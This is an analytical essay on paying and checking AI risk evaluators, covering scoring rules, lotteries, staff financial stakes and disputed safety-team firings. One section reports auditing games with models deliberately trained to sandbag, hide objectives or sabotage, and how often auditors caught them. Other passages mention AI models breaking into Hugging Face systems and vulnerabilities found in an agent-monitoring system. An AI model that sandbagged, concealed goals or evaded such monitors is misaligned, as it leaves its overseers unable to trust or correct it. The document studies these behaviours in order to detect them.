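The penalty for a distorted report has to be large enough to deter one. The evaluator in the earlier example would gain an average of $160,000 by writing a reassuring report. If a distorted report has a 20% chance of being re-checked, and a re-check catches the problem 80% of the time, the evaluator has a 16% chance of getting caught. Honesty then pays only if getting caught costs more than $1 million, which is two and a half years of profit from that client. If a lottery also assigns the next contract, the $160,000 gain disappears, and the penalty only needs to be large enough to make careful work worthwhile.

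Judgements are harder to re-check than individual facts. METR estimated from benchmark scores that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable choices of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. If a second team arrived at 1.4, that wouldn't show that the first had been dishonest or careless. Penalizing disagreement would encourage evaluators to guess what the second team will conclude, as red-teamers might under peer scoring. Re-checkers should therefore penalize errors in the data and calculations, and publish differences of judgement without tying payment to them.

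### Too few evaluators and immature methods

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but few organizations can assess a frontier model, and they are small compared with the developers. SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that even METR has too few staff to be a serious check on one company. Published safety research also gets little independent scrutiny. In a pilot for Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim, though the sample was small and only one person classified the papers.

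Steady funding might attract more evaluators. In both years of the Gujarat experiment, auditors offered to audit more plants than the researchers had to assign, partly because the fee was well above the usual price. But AI evaluators would have to compete for staff with the companies they evaluate, which pay very well. A new fund would probably need several years to list enough evaluators for a proper lottery.

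Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature, because the science of how people might lose control of AI is young and companies don't make standardized claims about this risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. A lottery would not solve this problem, since auditors would still have no agreed method to apply. Cotra wants the evidence to be public, because nobody can develop good safety standards by relying on opaque judgement.

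This objection is strongest for broad judgements, such as whether a model might secretly work against its developer, and weaker for the controls that the White House accord asks outsiders to assess. In October 2026, for example, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. They could show that these vulnerabilities existed without determining how likely an agent was to exploit them.

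### Secrets and withdrawn access

Developers have good reason to worry about evaluators they didn't choose, because secrets might leak from each new organization and a lottery would bring in new ones regularly. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information. Evaluators could reduce this risk by working on the developer's own equipment, as METR's team can at Anthropic. The body that runs the lottery could also bar evaluators from working for a competitor soon after an evaluation.

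The need for secrecy is a weaker argument for letting the developer decide what to redact. It knows best which details would help a competitor, but it also benefits from removing embarrassing ones, and readers can't tell which kind it has removed. A referee who had seen the full report could rule on each proposed redaction, and the complete version could still go to the board committee or a government agency.

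Evaluators can also depend on developers without taking their money, as METR did in its pilot assessment. SE Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a bank can't remove supervisors whose findings it dislikes.

So far, Anthropic does not seem to have withdrawn METR's access in response to criticism. In a May review, METR (2026) publicly concluded that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because its survey of how staff used Anthropic's models was weak. Anthropic still gave METR's team much deeper access that autumn. But this is one case, and it came when Anthropic was publicly arguing for more outside scrutiny. A developer under pressure to launch might react differently.

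Personal relationships are harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside. The Gujarat results are somewhat reassuring because the same firms became more honest when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, while an embedded evaluator may work alongside the same people for months.

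A legislature could give evaluators a right of entry, so that a developer couldn't shut them out after an unwelcome report. But evaluators would still need employees to speak to them frankly, and the developer may still be able to dismiss employees who do.

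## Whether a risk report can be checked

An evaluator with full access and no financial ties can still be wrong, and a developer can reward accurate reports only if it can recognise them. Incentive designs differ in the checks they require. The developer must see whether the incident happened before it pays for a forecast, and someone must reproduce the flaw before it pays a bounty, while peer prediction requires neither check.

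Forecasts of severe incidents are the hardest reports to check, because such incidents are rare and a good warning may stop them from happening.

### How long it takes to spot a biased forecaster

Suppose every release carries a 3% chance of a severe incident. One forecaster honestly reports 3% each time, while a colleague always reports 1%. The developer compares them by their Brier scores. When an incident occurs, the honest forecaster scores 0.0392 more than the colleague. When none occurs, the honest forecaster scores 0.0008 less. The average advantage of honesty per release is therefore

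0.03 × 0.0392 − 0.97 × 0.0008 = 0.0004

Under the earlier rule that paid $10,000 per point, that is worth $4.

The advantage varies far more than this from one release to the next. Its standard deviation is (0.0392 + 0.0008) × √(0.03 × 0.97), or about 0.0068. Averaging over n releases divides that figure by √n, which gives the standard error. For the average advantage to reach two standard errors, a common standard for ruling out luck, the developer needs

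n = (2 × 0.0068 / 0.0004)² ≈ 1,160 releases

At one release a month, that takes about 97 years. After 20 releases there is still a 54% chance that no incident has occurred, and in that case the forecaster who always says 1% has the better score. Using the logarithmic score only reduces the number of releases needed to about 840.

Honesty still earns the most on average under the scoring rule, but the developer can't use individual records to decide whom to believe or promote. Pooling many forecasters' records might show that they understate risk as a group, but not which of them do.

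### When a warning stops the release

The calculation assumes that the developer releases every model and sees what happens, but the red-team lead's forecast of 20% stops the release. Robin Hanson, who proposed using prediction markets to guide decisions, suggested cancelling the bets on any option the decision-maker doesn't choose. Under the $10,000 quadratic rule, cancelling the lead's payment would reward lying, because an honest lead would receive nothing, while one who reported 9% would get the model released and receive an expected $8,279.

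*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives a similar example. A company will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever is more likely to make a profit according to its prediction market. The market's current estimates are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. A trader who believes that solar's chance is 1/3 earns nothing by reporting only that, because the company then invests in wind and cancels the bets on solar. The trader does better by also claiming that wind has no chance. The company then chooses solar, the worse investment, and pays the trader for improving the solar forecast.

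The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule can fully ensure honest forecasts if the decision follows automatically from the forecast. A lead who believes the risk is 20% and one who believes it is 60% would both stop the release. There would then be no outcome to score, so no payment could give each of them a reason to report the number they believe.

*Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) describes rules with a weaker guarantee. They make honesty the best choice about any option the decision-maker might actually take, but not about the others. For example, the developer could pay the $10,000 quadratic score if it releases the model and a flat $9,100 if it doesn't. A lead who believes the risk is exactly 10% expects $9,100 either way. A lead who believes it is 20% expects only $8,279 from reporting 9% and getting a release,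 and so prefers the flat payment. A lead who believes it is 5% expects $9,525 from an honest forecast and a release. Chen and colleagues also show that a decision-maker can often skip the forecast and pay an expert to recommend the right action.

With either method, the developer learns that the lead puts the risk above 10%, but the lead has no reason to say whether it is 11% or 90%. The developer also can't tell whether the lead tested the model carefully before warning about it. A lead who tests nothing and warns about every model collects $9,100 each time.

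### Releasing a dangerous model by lottery

A developer that wants an honest risk estimate for a model it doesn't want to release has to leave some chance of releasing it anyway. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honesty strictly the best choice only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The same is almost always true with a single expert. The decision-maker then divides the expert's score by the probability it had assigned to choosing the option it took.

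They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question they know the assistant never marks. If the assistant might mark any question, and gives more weight to those picked less often, students have a reason to prepare for all of them.

If the developer still releases a model 1% of the time after a forecast of 20%, it must multiply the lead's quadratic payment by 100, so the lead receives $360,000 if an incident follows the release and $960,000 if none does. In the other 99% of cases the lead gets nothing. The lead's average payment is $8,400, the same as if the developer always released the model, and the lead can no longer gain by reporting 9%.

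The developer can make the chance of release as small as it likes, but the payments grow as the chance shrinks. If the chance were one in 10,000, the lead would win $96 million after a release without an incident. The developer would also have to release the model whenever the lottery required it, or at least convince its staff that it would. A company might accept this for a flaw it could fix within hours, but releasing a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would expose the public to a known danger to keep forecasters honest.

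Lotteries make more sense between options that the developer already considers acceptable, such as two sets of safeguards, but they can still reward false forecasts. In one of Chen and Kash's examples, a company picks each option with a probability proportional to its forecast chance of success. The market already shows the correct chances, 80% and 70%, but the next trader earns the most by changing both to 75%, so the company can no longer tell which option is better. Dividing the trader's payoff by the probability of picking the chosen option, as in the later paper, removes this incentive.

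### Forecasts that change the risk

A developer may respond to a warning by adding safeguards instead of cancelling the release. The outcome can then be scored, but the forecast has influenced it. Suppose the risk is 20% without further safeguards, and the developer removes half a percentage point of risk for each point in the lead's forecast. A forecast of 13.3% would be accurate, because the developer would reduce the risk by 6.7 points. But the lead's expected payment is highest with a forecast of 22.5%, which leads the developer to reduce the risk to 8.75%. Under the $10,000 quadratic rule, that forecast pays an average of $9,013, compared with $8,844 for the accurate one. The exaggerated forecast pays more because it makes an incident less likely, and the outcome is then easier to predict.

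The developer could ask what the risk would be without further safeguards, but it would never observe that outcome. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* avoids this problem by assuming that the decision doesn't affect what the expert is forecasting. That assumption may be reasonable when a company estimates demand for a product before funding its development, but it isn't for incidents that the developer is trying to prevent.

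Forecasters can also change the outcome. Chen and Kash mention employees who bet on a product's launch date and can delay the launch. Under the $10,000 quadratic rule, a red-teamer who has forecast a 70% chance of an incident receives $9,100 if one occurs and $5,100 if none does, and so would lose $4,000 by helping to fix the flaw. Shi, Conitzer and Guo designed scoring rules that don't reward people for causing harm in this way.

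### Near misses and pilot releases

A developer can check its staff's forecasts sooner by having them forecast near misses, which resemble severe incidents but are more common. An example is an attack that only the last of several safeguards blocked. Suppose near misses are ten times as common as severe incidents, so the honest forecaster reports 30% per release and the biased one 10%. The developer could then tell them apart after about 84 releases instead of 1,160. At one release a month, that would still take seven years, but the developer could also score weekly forecasts for models already in use.

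We can't tell from the number of near misses what fraction would turn into disasters, and nobody has data on that fraction for a kind of disaster that has never happened. If one in ten near misses becomes a disaster, a 30% chance of a near miss means a 3% chance of a severe incident. If only one in 100 does, the chance is 0.3%.

Researchers can try to learn more from a near miss by reproducing it. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes an attempt to recreate the behaviour of the OpenAI models that broke into systems at Hugging Face. One AI model invented scenarios, a second carried out the tasks in them, and a third judged whether the second had misbehaved. The researchers reproduced the behaviour from all four steps of the incident in another developer's model, although some steps took far more attempts than others. This method can show that another model can fail in the same way. But the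 share of invented scenarios in which it fails doesn't measure how likely it is to fail in real use, because that depends on how often similar situations arise.

A pilot release lets the developer observe a real outcome while limiting the harm. According to METR (2026), Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage drew partly on monitoring of internal and external pilot use. A developer could score forecasts about the pilot itself, and could run the pilot even after a moderately worrying forecast, so that a warning wouldn't always prevent the release that would test it.

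Small pilots provide little information about rare events. If 10,000 people use a model without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence), which would mean 3,000 incidents among 10 million users. Criminals may also wait for the full release. If a single user could cause a catastrophe, even a small pilot open to the public may be too dangerous.

### Judgement by a better-informed panel

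If the developer never releases a model, it could ask a panel to estimate later how dangerous the model was. The panel would have more time and more test results than the lead did, and the lead's pay would depend on how closely the original forecast matched the panel's estimate.

METR has had some of the access that such a panel would need. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, the company provided the unredacted report, a draft internal review by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team, and unpublished sample data from earlier assessments. But METR was judging a written argument, and nobody's pay depended on how well they had predicted METR's verdict.

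A panel's estimate is still an opinion. If the panel is usually too optimistic, a lead who is paid for predicting its estimate will learn to be too optimistic as well. Suppose the lead has seen evidence that puts the risk at 20%, but expects a panel without that evidence to settle on 8%. The lead then earns the most by reporting 8%, and the release goes ahead. The developer can reduce this problem by letting the lead send evidence to the panel. It should also hide the lead's forecast from the panel, whose members might otherwise adopt it, though neither step shows whether the panel is right.

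### Planting flaws to test the testers

A developer can know the right answer in advance if it plants the flaw itself. It gives testers some models that it has secretly trained to misbehave, along with some harmless ones, and compares the testers' reports with the truth. By the same standard of two standard errors, about ten planted flaws are enough to distinguish a tester who finds 80% of them from one who finds 40%.

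The harmless models are necessary because testers could otherwise get a perfect score by calling everything dangerous. Testers also mustn't know which model is the real candidate for release. That is hard to hide when the whole industry has heard that a new model is ready, so the developer might plant flaws in copies of that model. The developer would then have to make sure nobody released a flawed copy by mistake.

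Researchers have tried this in experiments called auditing games. In 2025 Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate a model they had trained to exploit errors in how its answers were scored and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams discovered the objective.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test. A red team prepared five models, two of which were *sandbagging*, which means performing worse on tests than they could. The other three were harmless, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to arouse suspicion. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours, when it could also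 train the models to see whether their performance jumped.

| Model | Truth | Estimated chance of sandbagging, first stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first stage and two in the second. After the first stage, it was confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. Yew, which it suspected most, was a copy of the harmless model the team had been using for comparison, with extra layers that did nothing. The team's estimates averaged a quadratic score of 0.37 in the first stage and 0.55 in the second. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.75.

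To win, the team had to give every sandbagger a sandbagging probability of at least 90% and every harmless model one of at most 50%. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its estimates to improve its chances. An organizer who wants honest probabilities should pay by a proper scoring rule instead. The game also involved only one team and a few models, so it can't provide a reliable detection rate. In an easier practice game, the team caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms.

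Flaws that nobody has tried to hide are easier to find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. A researcher who does similar work in the company's real audits correctly classified all five within two hours. An automated auditor had already tested the models in about 2,100 conversations, but its overall reports and average scores revealed only one saboteur. It had usually flagged sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but left this out when it condensed the results. A manager who reads only the summary of a risk report could miss a danger in the same way.

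People can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a set of 56 models for an AI agent to investigate repeatedly. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat access and 58.0% with the best extra tool. The types of model differed in how the researchers had planted the behaviour and trained the model not to confess. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type and 22.2% on the hardest. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would accuse a harmless one.

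Organizers also need to confirm that a planted flaw is present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that only seven of 13 models from a smaller version of the same set passed such a check. A model passed if it showed its planted behaviour in response to more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than an ordinary model did. It would be unfair to cut a tester's pay for finding nothing in the other six.

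Detection rates help a developer decide how much to trust a report that finds no problem. Suppose the developer initially estimates a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden behaviour. If an audit that catches 58% of such behaviours finds nothing, the chance falls to 9.5%. If the audit catches only 22%, the chance is still 16%. The developer has to estimate the initial 20% some other way, because the number of planted flaws in a test doesn't show how common natural ones are. Natural flaws may also be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of the kind they used can leave traces that make planted behaviours easier to detect. A developer can therefore use planted flaws to choose and pay its testers, but their detection rate on those flaws will probably overstate how many natural flaws they would catch.

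## Whether a bonus can outweigh a stake in the release

A developer that can check a forecast may still not get an honest one, because the forecaster may gain more from the release than from being right. Suppose the developer runs a pilot whatever the red-team lead forecasts, and the pilot always reveals whether the full release would cause a severe incident. The developer can then score every forecast, even one that stops the release. But an on-time release is worth $50,000 to the lead. The lead believes the risk is 20% and knows that the developer will release the model only if the forecast is below 10%.

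### Outbidding a $50,000 stake

Under the quadratic rule, a false report costs the lead, on average, the scale of the bonus times the square of the gap between the report and what the lead believes. A lead who believes 20% but reports 9% loses an average of 0.11² = 0.0121 times the scale. For that loss to outweigh $50,000, the scale must exceed $50,000/0.0121, or about $4.1 million.

An honest lead would then receive about $1.5 million if an incident occurred and $4.0 million if none did. The developer could subtract a fixed sum from both amounts without weakening the incentive, but the lead's pay would still vary by $2.5 million depending on the outcome.

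| Lead's true belief | Cost of reporting 9%, as a share of the scale | Scale needed to outweigh $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.0961 | $520,000 |
| 20% | 0.0121 | $4.1 million |
| 15% | 0.0036 | $13.9 million |
| 12% | 0.0009 | $56 million |
| 11% | 0.0004 | $125 million |

Accuracy pay is weakest just above the threshold because a small lie can change the decision there. The lead gains the same $50,000 from moving the forecast by three percentage points as by eleven, but the penalty is proportional to the square of the move. With a scale of $1 million, the lead would report 9% for any true belief between 10% and 31%. With $10 million, the range narrows to between 10% and 16%. The logarithmic rule penalizes this lie more heavily, but to deter it, the rule would still have to pay about $880,000 per point of score at a true belief of 20%, and about $10 million at 12%.

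Lies near the threshold also do the developer less harm. Suppose it set the threshold at 10% because the release is worth $10 million and an incident would cost $100 million. Releasing the model at a 20% risk would lose it $10 million on average, but releasing at 12% would lose only $2 million. A bonus that could vary by $42 million would make little sense as a way to prevent a $2 million loss. The public may disagree if the $100 million leaves out harm to other people.

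### Cancelling the stake

Boutilier proposed a cheaper solution in 2012, called a *compensation rule*:

payment = proper score − the reporter's benefit from the decision taken

The payment subtracts the reporter's benefit from the decision, so only the score is left. Boutilier proves that a payment rule makes honesty the best choice for a reporter with a known stake if and only if it has this form. If the score is strictly proper, honesty is strictly better than any other report.

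The theorem covers every proper score, and each proper score corresponds to a convex curve, meaning one that never bends downwards. The height of the curve at p is the total that an honest reporter with belief p can expect. For the quadratic rule, this is 1 − p(1 − p), times the scale. If the report is held fixed and the belief varies, the expected total follows a straight line that touches the curve at that report. Such a line never rises above a convex curve, so reporters can't expect a higher total from misstating their belief than from reporting it honestly.

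Applied literally, the rule would charge the lead for a release. A lead who honestly reported 5% would expect a score of $9,525 on a $10,000 scale, minus $50,000, and so would owe the developer about $40,000. The developer can avoid this by adding $50,000 to every payment. The lead then receives the score after a release, and the score plus $50,000 if the release stops. For a true belief of 20%, the averages are:

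| Report | Decision | Payment from the developer | Gain from the release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | Release | $8,279 | $50,000 | $58,279 |
| 20% | Stop | $58,400 | $0 | $58,400 |

Honest reporting now pays the lead $121 more than dishonest reporting, the same margin as for a lead with no stake. The scale is $10,000 instead of $4.1 million, but the developer pays an extra $50,000 whenever a warning stops a release.

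The added $50,000 also gives the reporter a reason to take part. Boutilier points out that a reporter might prefer to give no forecast and hope for a favourable decision. To prevent this, the reporter must be at least as well off reporting honestly as they would be if they got their preferred decision and no payment. An employer can make forecasting part of the job, but an outside evaluator could decline.

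The developer doesn't have to reveal its 10% threshold in advance. It can announce the score and promise to deduct whatever the lead gains from the developer's decision. Boutilier also considers keeping the threshold secret instead of compensating anyone. Secrecy reduces the temptation to lie, because the lead can't be sure a given number will get the model released, but doesn't remove it.

### When the developer misjudges the stake

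Suppose the developer thinks the release is worth $40,000 to the lead, but it is really worth $50,000. The compensation then leaves $10,000 of the lead's stake uncancelled. A lead whose true belief is 20% gains only $121 by reporting honestly under a $10,000 scale, so the scale must rise to 10,000/0.0121, or about $830,000, to cover the error. At a true belief of 12%, it must rise to about $11 million.

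Boutilier calculates that if the developer knows the value of each decision to the reporter to within a range of width δ, lying can gain the reporter at most 2δ. The worst case is when the developer guesses too low for one decision and too high for the other. If it always guesses the same point in each range, such as the middle, the limit falls to δ.

The penalty for a false forecast only has to be steep near the threshold, since a lie elsewhere doesn't change the decision. The extreme version is a bet at 10%. A lead who reports 10% or more wins $450,000 if the pilot shows that an incident would occur, and loses $50,000 if it doesn't. A lead who reports less neither wins nor loses. Someone who believes 12% expects to gain $10,000 by reporting it, enough to cover the developer's error without an $11 million scale. The developer could take most of a $50,000 loss out of the compensation. But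 it would have to keep the lead away from the pilot, because a lead who had given a warning would be $500,000 better off if the pilot went badly.

Overcompensating a lead for a stopped release encourages them to exaggerate the risk. If the release was worth $50,000 to the lead and the developer pays them $60,000 when it is stopped, the lead gains $10,000 by stopping it. Under the $10,000 scale, a lead who believes the risk is 5% loses only $25 on average by reporting 10%.

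This mistake is easy to make when the lead would feel guilty about an incident. In the earlier example, a lead who would suffer the equivalent of $500,000 from an incident already had the same 10% break-even point as the developer and needed no compensation. If the developer pays that person $50,000 for each stopped release, a release at a 5% risk becomes $25,000 worse for them than a stop, which gives them a reason to overstate the risk. The developer would have to reduce the compensation to account for the lead's guilt, which payroll records don't show.

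### Shares and promotions

Boutilier expects these problems to be manageable in many companies, because employees' interests are usually fairly close to the company's and outside consultants usually have little at stake in a particular decision. The first assumption is doubtful for AI staff with large shareholdings. Someone with $1 million in shares has a $50,000 stake in avoiding a delay that would cut the share price by 5%. An error of one percentage point in estimating that cut changes the estimated stake by $10,000.

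A stock market listing makes shares easier to value and sell. Since Anthropic went public in November 2026, its staff have depended less on company-run sales. The company can also observe how the market reacts to news of a delay, but not how it would have reacted to a delay that didn't happen, or what each employee expected.

The value of a promotion is even less certain. There seems to be no public evidence on how warnings affect promotions at AI developers, and neither the lead nor the developer could estimate the effect with much confidence. If a promotion is worth $100,000 a year and a warning makes it ten percentage points less likely, the warning costs the lead $10,000 a year on average.

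### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

The threat of dismissal can far outweigh all of these amounts. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang managed safety programmes.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had all mishandled sensitive information. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not give specific reasons or link the firings to METR or the incident. OpenAI said in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).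 It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problems went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The NPR article also quotes an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

The three researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*), the researchers write that Wang had been given access to the inbox for recruiting,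 that IT had failed to remove it when she asked, and that she reported the accidental click within minutes. They also deny leaking concerns about a new model to the press. They write that Balesni had coordinated his outside work with board members and senior executives and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

Koch and two co-authors argue in a commentary that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he isn't neutral, and the argument doesn't fit the reason Wang says she was given. METR declined to comment. OpenAI hasn't published its investigation or the rules it says the researchers broke, so the public can't tell which account is right.

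The dismissals can discourage reporting under either account. In the earlier example, the red-team lead would lose $1.5 million in unvested shares if fired. Each percentage point in the lead's estimate of the chance of being fired adds $15,000 to the expected cost of a warning. If colleagues don't know what the three did wrong, they may think ordinary contact with evaluators could get them fired. OpenAI could reduce that fear by setting out how staff may work with outside organizations, as the researchers ask. The company said on X that it agreed with their recommendations.

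### Staff fears about unreleased models

Some employees still voice their fears, at least anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from 24 November, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge feared executives would put profits before safety.

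OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. It also warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A compensation rule that covers only the release is therefore too narrow, because staff may also benefit from continued training and internal use. They could have a reason to play down the dangers of both even if the developer had cancelled their stake in the release.

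The article doesn't include what share of employees have these fears, or whether the sources gave their managers the same warnings. People who contact a journalist may be more worried than their colleagues. The account shows that some people with a financial stake still speak up, but we can't tell from it how many stay quiet because of that stake.

### Asking staff whether a model is dangerous

In February 2026 Anthropic surveyed 16 employees to help decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic." The answer affected which safety standard the model had to meet. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the benchmark scores set for ruling out this capability, so the company relied mainly on the survey and qualitative impressions. It reported that none of the employees surveyed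 believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic reached that result. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)," so sixteen people who each put the chance at 49% would have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at zero.

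Five participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the other eleven, to clarify what they meant. It concluded that they had either been judging the model against an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about it on reflection. One of the five never directly said that the model fell short. METR considered it more accurate to report that, after the follow-up, 15 participants put the chance below 50% and one had not directly answered.

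Following up on only the alarming answers biases a survey even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose four of 16 people really think a model meets a threshold and the other 12 don't, but a fifth of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. On average, 5.6 people will say yes, 2.4 of them by mistake. Following up with everyone who said yes corrects those 2.4 answers but misses the 0.8 people who mistakenly said no, so the final count is 3.2 instead of four.

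METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed people hard. But employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. The survey's wording could also have influenced them. They read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs to the decision, and its key table was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see." METR recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample, and either an option below 1% or a free choice of percentage. It still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of its own tests and the model's record in months of public use.

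None of these changes would remove the respondents' stakes. Anthropic later surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview, and one thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, according to a passage quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*. That person might have misread the question or seen something the other 17 had not. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that a third party should ideally survey or interview staff, managers and leaders. Employees might speak more freely to a third party that didn't pass their names to the company.

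Anthropic's later judgements have drawn on other evidence. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 cited internal measures of the pace of development and external testing in concluding that AI had not yet caused a sustained doubling of that pace. On 9 November, the company judged that its newest released model did not meet its threshold for such a doubling, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day, shortly before its shares began trading, it told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this statement on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's direction. The filing suggests that a large financial stake doesn't always keep a company from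 disclosing a risk, although a company selling shares can face lawsuits if it leaves out something important.

### Reducing the stake

The simplest alternative to a larger bonus is recusal, where people with a stake don't take part in the decision. Boutilier objects that organizations often need forecasts from those people. If an AI developer excluded everyone who owned its shares, it might have nobody left who had tested the model. The developer could instead ask the lead for logs and reproducible attacks, and have someone without shares estimate the risk. The lead could still leave out evidence, but would no longer choose the risk estimate used to decide on the release.

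A developer could also spread the decision over several people. Suppose it bases the decision on the median of five forecasts, and the lead thinks there is a 20% chance that their own forecast will decide the result. The lead's expected gain from a false report falls from $50,000 to $10,000, and the necessary bonus scale falls from $4.1 million to about $830,000. This doesn't help much if the other four own shares too, because all five may report low numbers.

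Changes to pay can shrink the stake itself. If the $50,000 is a launch bonus, the developer can replace it with salary. If it comes from shares, a lead can reduce the stake to $10,000 by exchanging $800,000 of a $1 million holding for cash or a broad investment fund. Letting the shares vest on fixed dates isn't enough, because a release can still raise their price.

When staff can sell their shares also matters. Suppose a release raises the share price by 5% and an incident would then cut the holding to half its original value. A lead who can sell $1 million of shares on launch day gains $50,000 whatever happens next. A lead who must hold them for 90 days after the release gains $50,000 if there is no incident but loses $500,000 if there is one, and so prefers a release only if the risk is below about 10%, as the developer does. A longer holding period makes the lead more careful. But shares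 can't fall below zero, so even if a catastrophe would destroy the company, this lead would break even at a risk of nearly 5%. If society wanted to stop releases with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the lead would still have a financial reason to support most of them.

Letting the lead's reports bypass the launch team doesn't change the lead's shareholding, but it can make retaliation less likely. If it reduced the chance of dismissal from 20% to 5%, the expected loss in the earlier example would fall from $300,000 to $75,000. For Opus 4.6, specialist teams wrote the capability report, a separate internal team criticized it, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety policy made the decision. Anthropic also now publishes a policy on reporting breaches of its safety policy and preventing retaliation, which is listed on its Responsible Scaling Policy page. The outside evaluators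 the company has begun to embed could provide another route. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says their role includes reporting incidents.

A reporting channel that bypasses the launch team works only if the people who receive the reports are willing to act and can protect the reporter. Balesni says he had been working with board members and senior executives, but he lost his job anyway. The three researchers sent their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies only after the company had dismissed them.

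## Whether rewards and penalties distort reporting

Rewards and penalties can distort reports even from people who gain nothing from a release. A generous bounty encourages people to report weak suspicions as well as real flaws, and punishing mistakes encourages people to hide them. Paying for warnings may also discourage people who would have given them out of conscience, although experiments have found different results on how often this happens.

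### When a weak suspicion is worth reporting

Suppose a red-teamer thinks there is a chance p that a suspected flaw is real. A confirmed report earns a reward R, a refuted one incurs a charge L, and writing either takes effort worth c. On average, the red-teamer gains by reporting if

p × R − (1 − p) × L − c > 0

or, rearranged, if

p > (L + c) / (R + L)

With a reward of $10,000, effort worth $200 and no charge, this threshold is 200/10,000 = 2%. Suspicions that only just meet it will produce 49 false alarms for every real flaw. A $500 charge raises the threshold to 700/10,500 = 6.7%, at which there are 14 false alarms for every real flaw.

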